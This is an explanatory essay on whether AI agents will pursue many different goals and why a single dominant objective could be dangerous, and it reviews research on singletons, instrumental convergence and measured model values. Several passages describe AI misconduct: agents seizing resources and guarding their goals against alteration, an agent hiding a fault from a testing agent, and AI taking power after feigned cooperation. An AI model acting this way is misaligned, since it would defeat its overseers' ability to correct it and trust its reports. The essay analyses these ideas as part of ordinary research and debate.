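# Whether AI agents will inevitably have many different goals, and the dangers of a single dominant objective

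## The two claims and the words they use

An AI agent is a computer system that chooses actions over many steps in pursuit of a goal. A program that is told to repair faulty software, plans the work and keeps going until its tests pass is clearly an agent, while a chatbot that answers one question and stops barely qualifies. Companies, governments and individuals are using more and more of these agents, and writers on AI disagree about where this leads. Some expect many agents pursuing different goals, while others expect one system, state or aim to prevail eventually. They also disagree about which outcome people should fear more.

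Two claims recur in this debate. The diversity claim is that economic and engineering pressures make AI agents with many different goals unavoidable, whatever anyone prefers. The danger claim is that a world run for one dominant objective would be dangerous, even if the objective looked harmless or admirable when someone chose it.

People often assert the two claims together, and they can sound like a single argument, but either can be true without the other. The diversity claim is a forecast, while the danger claim is a conditional about what would follow if one objective prevailed, so it could be true even if that never happens. If goals are going to converge, the diversity claim is false and the danger claim, if true, is urgent. If diverse goals are certain to come but a single well-chosen objective would have been safer, the forecast is right and is also bad news. Evidence that firms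 want specialised agents therefore has no bearing on whether a single objective would do harm, and proof that it would be catastrophic does not in itself make it less likely. The claims are connected only through human behaviour, since people who accept the danger claim may work to keep goals diverse.

### Agents, goals and principals

In the textbook definition, which the economist Wim Naudé repeats in *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an agent receives percepts (inputs from its environment) and performs actions, and some function maps the percepts to the actions. This definition is broad enough to include a thermostat. The debate about goals concerns a narrower class of systems, those that combine many actions to reach a result.

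A goal, or objective, is what an agent's choices tend to bring about, whether a person wrote it into an instruction, training instilled it unintentionally, or an observer can only infer it from what the system does. A principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. An instrumental goal is something an agent seeks because it helps with another goal, as money and computing power help with almost any goal. Two agents may therefore both acquire computing power for completely different purposes.

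Naudé notes that AI researchers often use "goal" and "utility function" interchangeably. A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. In expected utility theory, the model of rational choice used in both economics and AI, the agent multiplies each outcome's number by its probability, adds up the products for each available action, and takes the action with the largest total. This total is written E[*U*(*L*)], where *L* is the set of an action's possible outcomes and their probabilities. Actual AI systems may fit this model only loosely, but it helps define goal diversity, which is the degree to which agents would choose different outcomes in the same situation. If two agents that fit the model have the same options and information but choose differently for a reason other than a tie, their utility functions differ.

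Goal diversity is distinct from the number of agents and the range of their skills. A thousand copies of a trading program that all work for one fund share one goal. So do a translation agent and a coding agent that both work to increase the same company's sales. Conversely, two copies of one booking program have different goals if each is instructed to get its own passenger into the last seat on a flight. Their code and the wording of their instructions are identical, but the outcomes they are working towards cannot both happen.

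A dominant objective is a goal that prevails wherever it conflicts with others. Agents may still pursue and achieve other goals, as long as those goals don't conflict with it.

### Singletons

Much of the debate uses the word "singleton", borrowed from set theory, where it means a set with one member. In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) applied it to a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. Even a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach.

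The definition requires a single final authority but doesn't specify its goals. A world dictatorship or a democratic world republic could be a singleton. So could a superintelligent machine, one far more capable than people, if nothing else could threaten it or thwart its plans. Bostrom points out that a singleton might contain an enormous variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, and that its inhabitants or their elected representatives might decide what it does. A single supreme authority therefore need not have one narrow aim. Other writers use the word more strictly. Naudé uses it to mean a single superintelligent AI that dominates the planet, and a reader who applies that meaning to Bostrom's argument will think he is predicting something much more specific than he is.

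A world is unipolar if it has one centre of decisive power, and multipolar if it has several that cannot overrule each other. These terms, too, describe how power is distributed and don't specify the goals of those who hold it.

### Four possible worlds

If the number of controllers and the number of goals can vary separately, there are four combinations.

| | One goal | Many goals |
|---|---|---|
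| **One controller** | A superintelligent machine that nobody can overrule and that pursues one fixed aim | A democratic world republic whose citizens follow their own ends |
| **Many controllers** | Independent societies that have all come to hold the same values | Rival states and firms, each with agents working for its own interests |

The lower left-hand case is hard to classify. Bostrom imagines that all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures might come to accept fundamentally the same values. He also imagines a moral code whose followers favour one another, which makes joining in the self-interest of everyone still outside it. Neither scenario has a capital city or central machine, but Bostrom counts both as singletons because he treats the shared values, together with everyone who holds them, as an agency in a broad sense. The moral code counts only if it is prescriptive enough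 to coordinate behaviour across the whole of society. On his definition, three of the four worlds can therefore be singletons, and only a world of many controllers with many goals is clearly not one.

Agents with similar goals do not necessarily belong in that lower left-hand box. If a thousand firms each deploy an agent to maximise profit, the agents do not share a goal, because each pursues its own firm's profit, even at a rival's expense. They would share a goal only if they ranked the same outcomes in the same order.

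The diversity claim rules out the left-hand column but neither of the rows. It would be true in a world republic full of agents with different goals, and equally true in a world of rival powers. A dominant objective can also exist alongside a visible variety of goals. Bostrom suggests that a superintelligent singleton might deliberately increase the diversity inside its domain if that served its own goals, and that its presence might be almost undetectable in daily life. An observer in such a world would see many goals, and would learn which one was dominant only when some of the others interfered with it.

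### Three meanings of "inevitable"

In the strict sense, an outcome is inevitable if it will happen whatever anyone does. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) come close to claiming this in *The future of AI is already written*. They write for Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and they argue that agents able to replace human workers entirely "will inevitably be created" because they will be far more useful than tools that only assist. In their view, the only choice is whether to hasten the change or wait for others to make it. A claim this strong is false if any feasible course of action would prevent the outcome, even if nobody ever takes that course.

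On the weaker, default reading, the outcome follows from people's incentives unless enough of them act together to stop it. A treaty that prevented the outcome would not refute this claim, because the claim makes an exception for coordinated action. The forecast therefore depends on who could coordinate. Bostrom regards the ability to solve global coordination problems as the one property that all singletons share, so the forecast no longer applies if a singleton forms and chooses a different outcome.

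On the weakest reading, "inevitable" only means likely. Bostrom made a forecast of this strength when he wrote that intelligent life from Earth would more likely than not form a singleton eventually. He reasoned from the growth of social organisation, from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international bodies, and allowed that the question was open. Such a forecast can turn out wrong through luck or policy even if the reasoning behind it was sound.

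Writers switch between these readings, usually by arguing for the default one and concluding with the strict one. They also switch between time frames. "It will happen eventually" and "it will happen within ten years" require different evidence, and a delay of several decades might matter a good deal to the people who live through it.

### The argument from competition

The case for inevitability is usually that those who refuse a useful technology fall behind those who adopt it. The adopters then win the refusers' customers, territory or influence, or frighten them into adopting it too. So the technology spreads either way, and refusing affects only who profits.

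Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who went on to direct frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, published an academic version of this argument in a 2015 paper on technological determinism. Technological determinism is a family of views that hold that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society. He restated the argument in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. Opponents of determinism often say that technology merely opens a door and forces nobody through it. Dafoe replies that military and economic competition "forces us through".

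The mechanism is selection at several levels. On a small scale, a group can build what it likes, for reasons of taste or belief. For its way of living to last and spread, it needs resources, so it has to compete economically. War is a level of selection above economic competition, and it was a constant threat for most of history. Groups also anticipate these pressures, which Dafoe compares to aircraft designers testing a wing in a wind tunnel so they don't have to learn from a crash. Competition can therefore govern behaviour through long periods of peace, which makes its influence hard to see in any single decision.

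His main example is Japan, which made a real choice to give up firearms and kept to it until an outside power decided to override it. In the account he gave 80,000 Hours, the Tokugawa rulers gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make firearms, and Japan went without the technology for roughly 200 years. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships, showed what his cannon could do to the shore, and promised to return with more ships. After about fifteen years of upheaval, Japan deliberately set out to learn from the West.

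The case illustrates the argument and the conditions it depends on. The technology must give its adopters an advantage they can use against those who abstain. At least one capable group must adopt it without anyone being able to prevent that, and the resulting pressure must reach the abstainers. Rob Wiblin, who conducted the interview, observed that Japan was surrounded by sea and that a country on the Asian steppe would not have been left alone for two centuries. He also doubted that modern Britain, with nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, makes its choices out of fear of invasion. Dafoe conceded that military competition has declined a great deal, though he thinks the fear of losing ground to an adversary still influences domestic politics.

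Competitive pressure works on a group only while it has rivals, a further condition that matters especially for AI. If one actor gained a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to overcome all opposition, it could do as it pleased, and the argument from competition would no longer apply to it.

Even where every condition holds, the argument supports only adoption, which tends to make groups more alike. Japan ended the century with steamships and cannon much like those of its rivals. Applied to AI, the argument gives some reason to expect capable agents to become common, as Barnett and colleagues conclude, but it does not by itself give any reason to expect their goals to differ. Competition might equally reward a single set of goals, such as growth and accumulating resources, and eliminate the rest. The diversity claim also needs the premise that difference itself is an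 advantage, because agents fitted to particular tasks or principals do better than agents that all pursue one thing.

Many historians and sociologists of technology reject the whole approach. Social constructivists study how particular people came to particular decisions, and they find rival designs, dead ends and accidents where determinists see a trend. They also object on political grounds that talk of inevitability stops citizens from imagining alternatives. Part of Dafoe's answer is that researchers tend to find choice when they study events up close and patterns when they study the long run, and both may be right about their own subject. He also thinks that people who want to change history are better off knowing where the system will be hard to change.

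The order in which technologies arrive may be one thing people can change. Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, a reply to Mechanize, rejects total determinism and maintains that people can achieve differential technological development, which means developing safer technologies before riskier ones. Dafoe considers the idea very important but doubts how often it can work, since someone has to spot two viable paths before the market does and then foresee where each leads. They disagree about how much influence people can have, and only the strict reading of "inevitable" would settle that in advance.

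### Who has held which view

On the side of diversity, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has predicted a large population of AIs with many different goals, and the engineer Eric Drexler has argued that advanced AI may consist of many specialised services. In *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Rifat reports from a 2023 panel that Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training systems by reward), thinks agents with differing goals can live peacefully with people and wants to avoid dominance by anyone. The panel members agreed that technological progress can look inevitable, but that history is full of unforeseen downturns and individual decisions can matter.

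The contrary forecast has prominent supporters. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) attribute a "dominance doctrine" to writers such as Leopold Aschenbrenner and Dan Hendrycks. It holds that the first actor to build superintelligence will gain a decisive strategic advantage. On this view, AI takes over AI research, even a small lead then widens faster than rivals can close it, and the leader turns its advantage into weapons or defences nobody can match. This forecast concerns how many actors will be in control, not how many goals the winner would serve. Several of the people they quote hope that a coalition of democracies will come out ahead, which would put one bloc in charge of a world that still had many aims.

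Others expect people to lose control of superintelligent AI altogether. Some picture a single system that seizes power after appearing to cooperate for a time, while others picture a gradual handover to many systems across the economy and government, so they do not all support the same forecast. A third group expects AI to replace much human work without giving any one actor the means to defeat all the others, although some of its members still warn of extreme concentrations of power.

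Bostrom fits neither side. He expects a singleton and thinks a good one could end arms races and other contests that independent powers cannot stop by themselves, but he warns that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it.

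## What it takes for AI agents to have different goals

Much of the evidence offered for the claim that AI agents will have diverse goals is about how many agents companies run or how specialised those agents are, not about their goals. The number of agents can range from a single copy to millions, and they can have different skills, such as translating contracts or repairing software. Agents can also differ in their instructions, meaning what a principal has told them to do on a particular job, and in the values they acquire through training. These values are tendencies that persist from one job to the next and determine what an agent does when its instructions leave a choice open. For example, a model that refuses to forge a receipt for any client shows a trained value. In this field, "values" and "preferences" mean regularities in a system's choices, without implying anything about feelings.

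Only instructions and trained values can make AI agents' goals differ, because goal diversity is separate from how many agents there are and how skilled they are. A weak chess program and a strong one have the same goal, to win, and their results differ only because one plays better.

Three imaginary cases combine these differences in different ways.

| | A thousand copies of one model, serving rival clients | A team of specialists with one employer | Two agents with opposed final goals |
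|---|---|---|---|
| **Number** | Large | Small | Two |
| **Skills** | The same | Different | The same or different |
| **Instructions** | Opposed | Different parts of one job | Possibly opposed |
| **Trained values** | The same | The same or different | Possibly opposed |
| **Do the goals differ?** | Yes, wherever the clients' interests conflict | Only if an agent would put its own part of the job before the employer's interest | Yes, even while both agents are doing the same things |

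Suppose the thousand copies negotiate rents, some for landlords and some for tenants. Like the two booking programs that compete for one seat, they have opposed goals despite identical training. Their shared values still affect how they act where their instructions don't cover a situation. If the model won't lie about damp in the cellar, no copy will, whichever side it represents.

A software company's team might include an agent that writes code, one that tests it and one that drafts the manual. These agents have different tasks, but whether they have different goals depends on what they do when the tasks conflict. Suppose the coding agent can finish by Friday only if it hides a fault from the testing agent. If it reports the fault because hiding it would hurt the company, its task is its share of a common goal. The team has at least two goals if the agent hides the fault because its developers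 rewarded only finished features.

### Opposed goals, same means

An agent whose final goal is to preserve a forest and another whose final goal is to clear it for farmland could not both succeed, yet for months they might behave almost identically, earning money, renting computing power and making friends in local government. Bostrom calls this pattern instrumental convergence. In 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with almost any goal would tend to acquire resources, protect themselves, improve their own abilities and guard their goals against alteration. Bostrom generalised the argument and paired it with his orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal.

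Suppose an agent assigns the value *S* to success and the lower value *F* to failure, and has a chance *p*(*r*) of succeeding with resources *r*. Its expected utility is *p*(*r*)*S* + (1 − *p*(*r*))*F*, which equals *F* + *p*(*r*)(*S* − *F*). Because *S* − *F* is positive, anything that raises *p*(*r*) raises expected utility, whatever the agent counts as success. An agent that wants to protect a forest and one that wants to destroy it therefore both prefer more money to less, because money raises their chance of success.

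The argument holds only if extra resources improve an agent's chance of success by enough to justify what it gives up to acquire them. An agent that has to translate one page by noon gains nothing from a data centre, and an agent whose goal includes staying within a budget could fail by overspending. So the incentive to acquire money and computing power should be strongest for agents with open-ended goals, and weak or absent for those with small tasks that have a clear end.

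If agents with opposed goals can act alike for a long time, similar behaviour is poor evidence of similar goals. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) treats goals and actions as two descriptions of the same thing. A full description of an agent's goals in a given environment determines its actions, except when options tie, and an observer can infer the goals from the actions. But that inference only works if the observer sees situations in which the candidate goals would lead to different actions, and the two forest agents may not face one until they bid for the land.

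Agents can also come into conflict over means they both want, since one agent cannot spend money that another holds. If Omohundro is right that agents protect their goals, differences between their goals should last. An agent has a reason to prevent others from rewriting its goal, because it could expect its future self to stop pursuing the current one. On this view, two agents' different goals would not converge merely because both agents became more capable.

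### Whose goals an agent serves

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people want them to. Korinek and Balwit's main point is that whether a system is aligned depends on whose goals are considered. A system is directly aligned if it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, regardless of its effects on others, and socially aligned if its goals are consistent with those of society more broadly, taking into account everyone it affects.

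Two invented developers illustrate the difference between direct and social alignment. Ted wants his program for screening job applications to be free of racial bias, so he removes the variable for race. The program still picks up the bias from names, addresses and schools. This is a failure of direct alignment, because Ted does not get what he wanted. Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network for longer. It succeeds, so it is directly aligned. But it also sharply increases political polarisation, which makes it socially misaligned, and Mark leaves it running after he finds out.

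If direct alignment were perfect, every agent would do exactly what its operator wanted, so the agents' goals would vary as much as their operators' goals and conflict wherever those did. Errors in alignment add further variety. Korinek and Balwit divide direct alignment into three steps: the operator has to identify her goals, convey them to the agent, and rely on the agent to translate them correctly into actions. An error at any step can leave the agent pursuing a goal that nobody intended.

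Perfect social alignment would have the opposite effect. It would use a social welfare function, a formula that combines everyone's welfare into a single ranking of outcomes. If every agent followed the same formula, they would all share one goal, even if there were millions of them with different skills. Korinek and Balwit consider this ideal unattainable. They expect society to agree instead on a partial ordering, which ranks some outcomes and leaves others unranked, and to enforce it through social norms, laws, markets and the design of the AI systems. Agents could all respect such an ordering and still have different goals for the unranked outcomes. The rent negotiators are in roughly this position, since they share a rule against lying but have opposed aims about the price.

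### Whether models' values are growing alike

Experiments are needed to find out how much of the variety in agents' goals comes from training, before any principal has given an instruction. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to recover the utility functions of 23 language models, the text-producing systems that most current agents run on. They wrote 500 short descriptions of events, such as receiving a kayak, a ten per cent fall in global poverty and a devastating asteroid strike. They showed each model two events at a time and asked which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. In most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they presented the events in both orders.

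Models do not always give the same answer twice, so the researchers used a formula that allows for noise. It gives each outcome *x* an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), which measures how much that utility fluctuates from one answer to the next. The probability that a model picks *x* over *y* is then

Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When the two averages are equal, the model picks each outcome half the time. When they differ by exactly the square root in the formula, it picks the better one about 84 per cent of the time. Choices fit this pattern well only if they are reasonably consistent with one another, which makes the quality of the fit a test of whether a model has stable preferences at all.

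Utility functions fitted the preferences of more capable models better. Mazeika and colleagues measured capability by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*, occurred less than one per cent of the time in the largest models. The researchers then compared the models' utilities using cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers follow the same pattern. High-scoring models had much more similar utilities than low-scoring ones, even across model families. On 150 proposals for United States policy, most models also clustered together on the political left.

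This is the best evidence against diversity in trained values. The researchers suggest that it comes from pre-training, when a model learns to predict huge quantities of text, because developers use overlapping text. They did not test this hypothesis.

Part of the rise in similarity may come from models answering more consistently. A small model that often answers at random will have noisy utilities, which correlate weakly with any other model's. As this noise falls, the correlations between models should rise even if their underlying preferences stay as far apart as before. The measurements do not separate this effect from real convergence.

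Two models can have similar utilities for some events and still be rivals. Of the twenty sample events that Mazeika and colleagues list, twelve begin with "You", including "You receive $500,000." When two models both rank this event highly, each is ranking an outcome in which it receives the money itself. Their preferences match but can conflict, like those of two firms that each want the largest share of a market. Only events such as a fall in global poverty test whether two models would choose the same world.

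Some of the results bear on instrumental convergence. The researchers wrote twenty very short stories in which an early state makes a good or bad ending more likely, as working hard makes promotion more likely. The more capable the model, the more it valued each early state according to the ending it made likely. This effect vanished when the researchers reversed the odds, so that hard work made promotion less likely. Larger models also gave lower rankings to futures in which their strongest preferences had reversed, as Omohundro's argument predicts. The researchers stress that this does not show present models resisting change. The results on power were mixed. Models moderately liked outcomes that gave an AI power without coercion, and this did not grow with capability. Most of the more capable models disliked coercive power more strongly than less capable models did.

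Further training can undo a convergence that comes from training data. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a small version of Llama, Meta's openly available model, to match the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. Instructions alone can have an even larger effect. When the researchers told a larger Llama model to answer as particular politicians, the utilities it expressed as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, while those it expressed as Sanders and as Donald Trump were nearly unrelated, with a correlation of only 0.13.

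### Where models part company

Average similarity is a poor guide to what happens when two good things conflict. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang et al., 2025) introduces LitmusValues, a test built around 3,000 written dilemmas. In one, an AI discovers that another AI has been faking results, but exposing it would halt clinical trials that are helping terminally ill patients. Each dilemma offers two actions, and each action is labelled with one or more of sixteen values, such as Truthfulness, Care or Privacy. Each choice a model makes counts as a win for the chosen action's values, and the wins are used to rank that model's values by Elo rating, the system used to rank chess players.

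The researchers ran the test on more than twenty models. Privacy ranked first or second in every developer's flagship model, while Creativity, Adaptability and Learning were consistently near the bottom. The flagships differed on Care, which ranked in the top three for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3, but tenth for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and eleventh for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In one dilemma, an AI writing teacher whose instructions cover only the technical side of grading finds a coded plea for help about a student's home life. Gemini and DeepSeek alerted a human, but GPT-4.1 and Claude did not.

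Extra reasoning time made little difference to the rankings, and models of different sizes from the same family usually ranked values similarly. A model's priorities therefore seem to depend more on how its developer trains it than on how capable it is. Chiu and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet both to write the dilemmas and to label them, so how it interprets each value may have affected the results. Human annotators checked 150 of the dilemmas and largely accepted the labels. The researchers warn that the test is only in English and may favour Western ideas about values.

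Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for disagreement on a much larger scale in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*. A model spec is a document in which a developer sets out how its models should behave. The researchers drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that earlier work had observed in Claude's conversations, and had AI models write requests that force a choice between the two values in each pair. In one example, a user wants a paragraph assuring the company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely cut IT costs by half, with no caveats.

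Twelve models answered the requests: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, and one each from Google and xAI. Another model then scored every reply from 0 to 6 according to how strongly it favoured each value. At least two models disagreed significantly in over 220,000 of the more than 300,000 scenarios, and most of the models disagreed in over 70,000. For most values, the models differed clearly by company. Claude models consistently prioritised ethical responsibility and Gemini emotional depth, while OpenAI's models and xAI's Grok favoured efficiency. For some values, including social equity and business effectiveness, the differences did not follow company.

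These totals don't measure how often models disagree in ordinary use, because Zhang and colleagues designed the scenarios to provoke disagreement. They also tested only one model each from Google and xAI, so it is impossible to tell whether either one is typical of its company's models.

Not every disagreement reflects a difference in goals. After removing near-duplicates, the researchers still had 26,295 scenarios in which OpenAI's five models disagreed sharply, even though the company trains them all to follow one spec. The spec appears to be part of the cause. All five models broke it in 1.1 per cent of a random sample of the scenarios, but in 5.1 per cent of those where they disagreed sharply. The researchers traced such cases to principles that contradict each other, such as assuming the user's good intentions and refusing information that could do harm. Three AI judges who applied the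 spec to the same replies agreed only moderately. Some of the variety is therefore an unintended result of vague drafting, and a clearer spec might remove it, but differences would remain between companies that want different things from their models.

Mazeika's team found that models' preferences were becoming more similar, and Zhang's team found tens of thousands of cases on which models disagreed, but both findings can be right. If the utilities of two models were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9, an invented figure that would count as very similar, the models would still rank about one pair of outcomes in seven in opposite orders. Mazeika's 500 events form 124,750 possible pairs, so the two models would disagree on nearly 18,000 of them. A broad sample mostly contains pairs on which almost everyone agrees, such as a new species and an asteroid strike, while Zhang's team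 searched specifically for cases that divide models. Chiu's results show both patterns, with agreement about Privacy and a wide split over Care.

The two studies also tested mostly models from different periods. Mazeika's team tested models from 2024 and earlier, while Zhang's team included several from 2025. Both teams tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but two shared models are too few to show whether models' values have become more or less similar since then.

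### Models that write their own instructions

If training leaves models with distinct values, those values should show most clearly when nobody supplies a goal. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, tested this by letting models write their own system prompts. A system prompt is the standing text a model reads before each conversation, which companies use to tell an agent what its job is. Each model began with an empty prompt. It could draft a new version, try it in test conversations, and then either adopt it and repeat the process or declare that it had finished. Stroganov set no goal in some runs, told the model to make itself happier in others, and in the rest told it to make itself better, leaving it to define "better". Six models from four companies completed each version three times, for a total of 54 runs.

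The models wrote down similar values. Clarity, curiosity and honesty each appeared in at least five of every model's nine runs, usually from the first draft. Helpfulness appeared that often for every model except OpenAI's GPT-4o, which included it in only four runs. A search of all 134 prompts from the runs without a set goal found no words about domination, deception or seeking power.

Their behaviour was much less alike. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declared themselves finished in every run, often after one to three rounds. GPT-4o did so in only one of nine runs. Stroganov let another of its runs continue past the usual limit of 20 rounds, and it was still rewriting itself at round 101. The other three models fell in between, and for some of them the result depended a good deal on his instructions. Grok-4 stopped in every run where it had no goal or was trying to be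 happier, but never when its task was to improve itself.

Each model also had a recognisable vocabulary. Stroganov measured the overlap in value words between pairs of final prompts, on a scale from 0 to 1, and found an average of 0.59 for prompts by the same model and 0.48 for prompts by different models. The gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small, and even prompts by different models shared many value words.

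The study is exploratory. With three runs per condition, one different result changes a model's rate by 33 percentage points. The companies may also add hidden instructions even when the prompt is empty, and these instructions, or the similar training that assistants receive, could explain some of the common vocabulary. Most importantly, the list of shared values describes only the text of the prompts, and a model that writes "be honest" may not behave honestly.

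### Whether stated preferences predict conduct

Goal diversity, as defined earlier, concerns what agents would choose, so asking models what they prefer helps measure it only if their answers match their choices. Chiu and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet direct questions, such as which of two named values is more important, and compared the answers with the choices the same models made in the dilemmas. Both models ranked Privacy fourteenth of sixteen values when asked, but first when they had to act in a story. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude. These results suggest that a model's stated priorities are almost useless for predicting its choices. They don't show that models do the opposite of what they say, because with only sixteen values, chance could easily produce correlations of this size.

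Chiu and colleagues class the utility method as another way of collecting stated preferences, which would make it vulnerable to the same objection. This is partly fair, because the choices were hypothetical and the answers had no consequences. But Mazeika and colleagues asked about concrete events and inferred the values from thousands of answers, which can uncover things a direct question would miss. They report that GPT-4o may deny valuing people of one country above those of another, even though its choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

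The researchers anticipated the objection that models respond to the wording of a question and have no preferences behind it. They translated the questions into seven languages, changed the phrasing and labels, and placed the questions inside long software records, and the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini hardly changed. They also addressed the objection that models sometimes pick whichever option comes first, regardless of its content. They interpret this as how models express indifference when they have to choose one option, and point out that treating such answers as ties improves predictions of the model's other choices. Both replies support the claim that the preferences are stable, but they don't show that the preferences govern what a model does.

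To test whether the utilities matched the models' answers to open questions, the researchers asked questions such as which painting the models would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models gave the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time. This is a real connection, but the utilities mispredicted many choices, and the connection is between one kind of text and another.

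Models' choices in the dilemmas of Chiu and colleagues have some power to predict their behavior on other tests. Across 28 models, those that rated Privacy highly tended to do better on HarmBench, which tests whether models refuse to help with things like cybercrime and biological weapons (a correlation of 0.51). Those that rated Care highly tended to do worse (−0.48). Correlations of this size explain about a quarter of the variation, and many of the 28 models are closely related, so they are weaker evidence than 28 independent cases would be. Chiu and colleagues call the dilemma choices "revealed preferences", a term economists normally keep for choices with real consequences, such as purchases, whereas these models chose between two actions in a story.

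None of these studies followed agents that held money, worked for rival clients or pursued a goal for weeks, the conditions in which differences in goals would matter most. Stroganov's runs come closest because they recorded whether a model actually stopped or carried on. The models' stated values predicted their behaviour poorly. GPT-4o kept using the common vocabulary of honesty and clarity through a hundred revisions, and it described one of them as a "remarkable evolution". Stroganov then took twenty of the changes it had made while trying to improve itself and compared answers written before and after each one. GPT-4o judged the answers without knowing which was which, and it could not reliably tell them apart for any of the twenty changes.

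## The economic argument that goals will differ

If training leaves language models with broadly similar preferences, most of the variety in agents' goals will have to come from the people and organisations that use them. The economic argument for the diversity claim is that ordinary buying and selling will supply this variety without anyone planning it. It has five premises:

1. Computing power is scarce, so every step an agent takes costs somebody money.
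2. Tasks differ in how much a good result is worth.
3. Knowledge of local needs lies with the people on the spot, and no central office has all of it.
4. Cheaper agents that specialise in particular jobs will therefore win many tasks from the most capable general models.
5. The owners of these agents want different things.

Only the premise about owners concerns goals. The others concern costs and knowledge, and they could all be true even if every agent worked for the same owner.

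### Patchwork AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a single system that can do any task people routinely do. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) argue on grounds of cost that this level of ability may first appear in a network of narrower agents that pass work to one another. They call this the patchwork AGI hypothesis.

Their example is a financial report. A coordinating agent asks a second agent to find market news and company filings. A third extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings, and a fourth writes and runs code to look for trends. The coordinating agent then combines the results into a summary that none of the four could have produced alone.

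Tomašev and colleagues expect such networks to form because, for most tasks, the extra quality of a frontier model, one of the most capable available, rarely justifies its price. Businesses therefore choose something cheaper that is "good enough". Even if frontier models became much cheaper, custom models might still cost slightly less. Developers would then put much of their effort into routers, programs that send each task to a suitable agent. Agents also specialise because of the software around the model, which gives it tools and a fixed way of working. Software that builds in the practices of one trade can make an agent better at that trade and worse at others.

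How quickly this happens depends on the cost of connecting agents. Shared standards, such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, lower that cost by letting an agent discover and use tools or other agents without custom programming. If connections remain expensive, Tomašev and colleagues expect the network to stay sparse and general ability to emerge later. If the cost falls almost to zero, the network could grow faster than anyone can build safeguards for it.

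The hypothesis is about where general ability will come from and is compatible with almost any arrangement of goals. Tomašev and colleagues allow that agents might compete in a market or cooperate in a closely aligned group. They add that the agents may be copies of one base model, which they consider an advantage because it reduces misalignment within the group. All four agents in their example work towards the same report.

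### Local knowledge

The premise about local knowledge comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. He argued in 1945 that no central planner could collect the knowledge an economy depends on, because much of it consists of temporary facts about particular places, such as which machine is idle this week. Prices let people respond to facts they don't know. When tin becomes scarcer, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without having to know why it is scarce.

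An AI agent that knows how one clinic schedules its nurses may serve that clinic better than a more capable model that doesn't, so there is a market for agents that fit local conditions. But AI may make local knowledge easier to centralise. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), a survey of open questions for economists, points out that people communicate slowly and know more than they can put into words, whereas artificial agents can exchange information almost instantly. A hospital group could pool the records and experience of all its clinics' agents, which would remove part of Hayek's reason for leaving decisions to each clinic.

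Where knowledge does remain local, Hayek's argument favours local decisions, but these don't require local goals. A supermarket chain whose only goal is profit would benefit from letting an agent in each branch order the stock. The agents in Leeds and Lisbon would order different things because their customers differ, but they would all have the same goal of increasing the chain's profit.

### A cheap model with an expensive one behind it

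A simple calculation shows why cheaper models win work. Suppose a frontier model costs $10 a task and always succeeds, while a small model costs $1 and succeeds 90 per cent of the time. A company tries the small model first, checks the result, and sends any failure to the frontier model. Every task costs $1, and one in ten costs a further $10, so the average cost is

$1 + 0.1 × $10 = $2.

The company saves $8 a task compared with using the frontier model for everything. In general, if the small model costs *s*, the frontier model costs *f*, and the small model succeeds with probability *p*, trying the small model first is cheaper whenever

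*s* + (1 − *p*)*f* < *f*, or *p* > *s*/*f*.

At these prices, the small model is worth trying if it succeeds just over 10 per cent of the time. A very unreliable model can therefore find buyers if it is cheap and its failures are easy to detect. The saving disappears if the price gap closes. If the frontier model cost $1.05, the small model would have to succeed more than 95 per cent of the time.

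The calculation assumes that checking is free and catches every failure. If the company catches only half of them, fewer tasks go to the frontier model and the average cost falls to $1.50, but 5 per cent of results are wrong. The company saves $8.50 a task compared with using the frontier model for everything, which is worthwhile only if an error costs less than $170, since 5 per cent of $170 is $8.50. A mistranslated product review probably costs less than that, but a mistake in a drug dose could cost far more. The same company might therefore use the small model for reviews and the frontier model for doses, which illustrates the premise that tasks differ in value.

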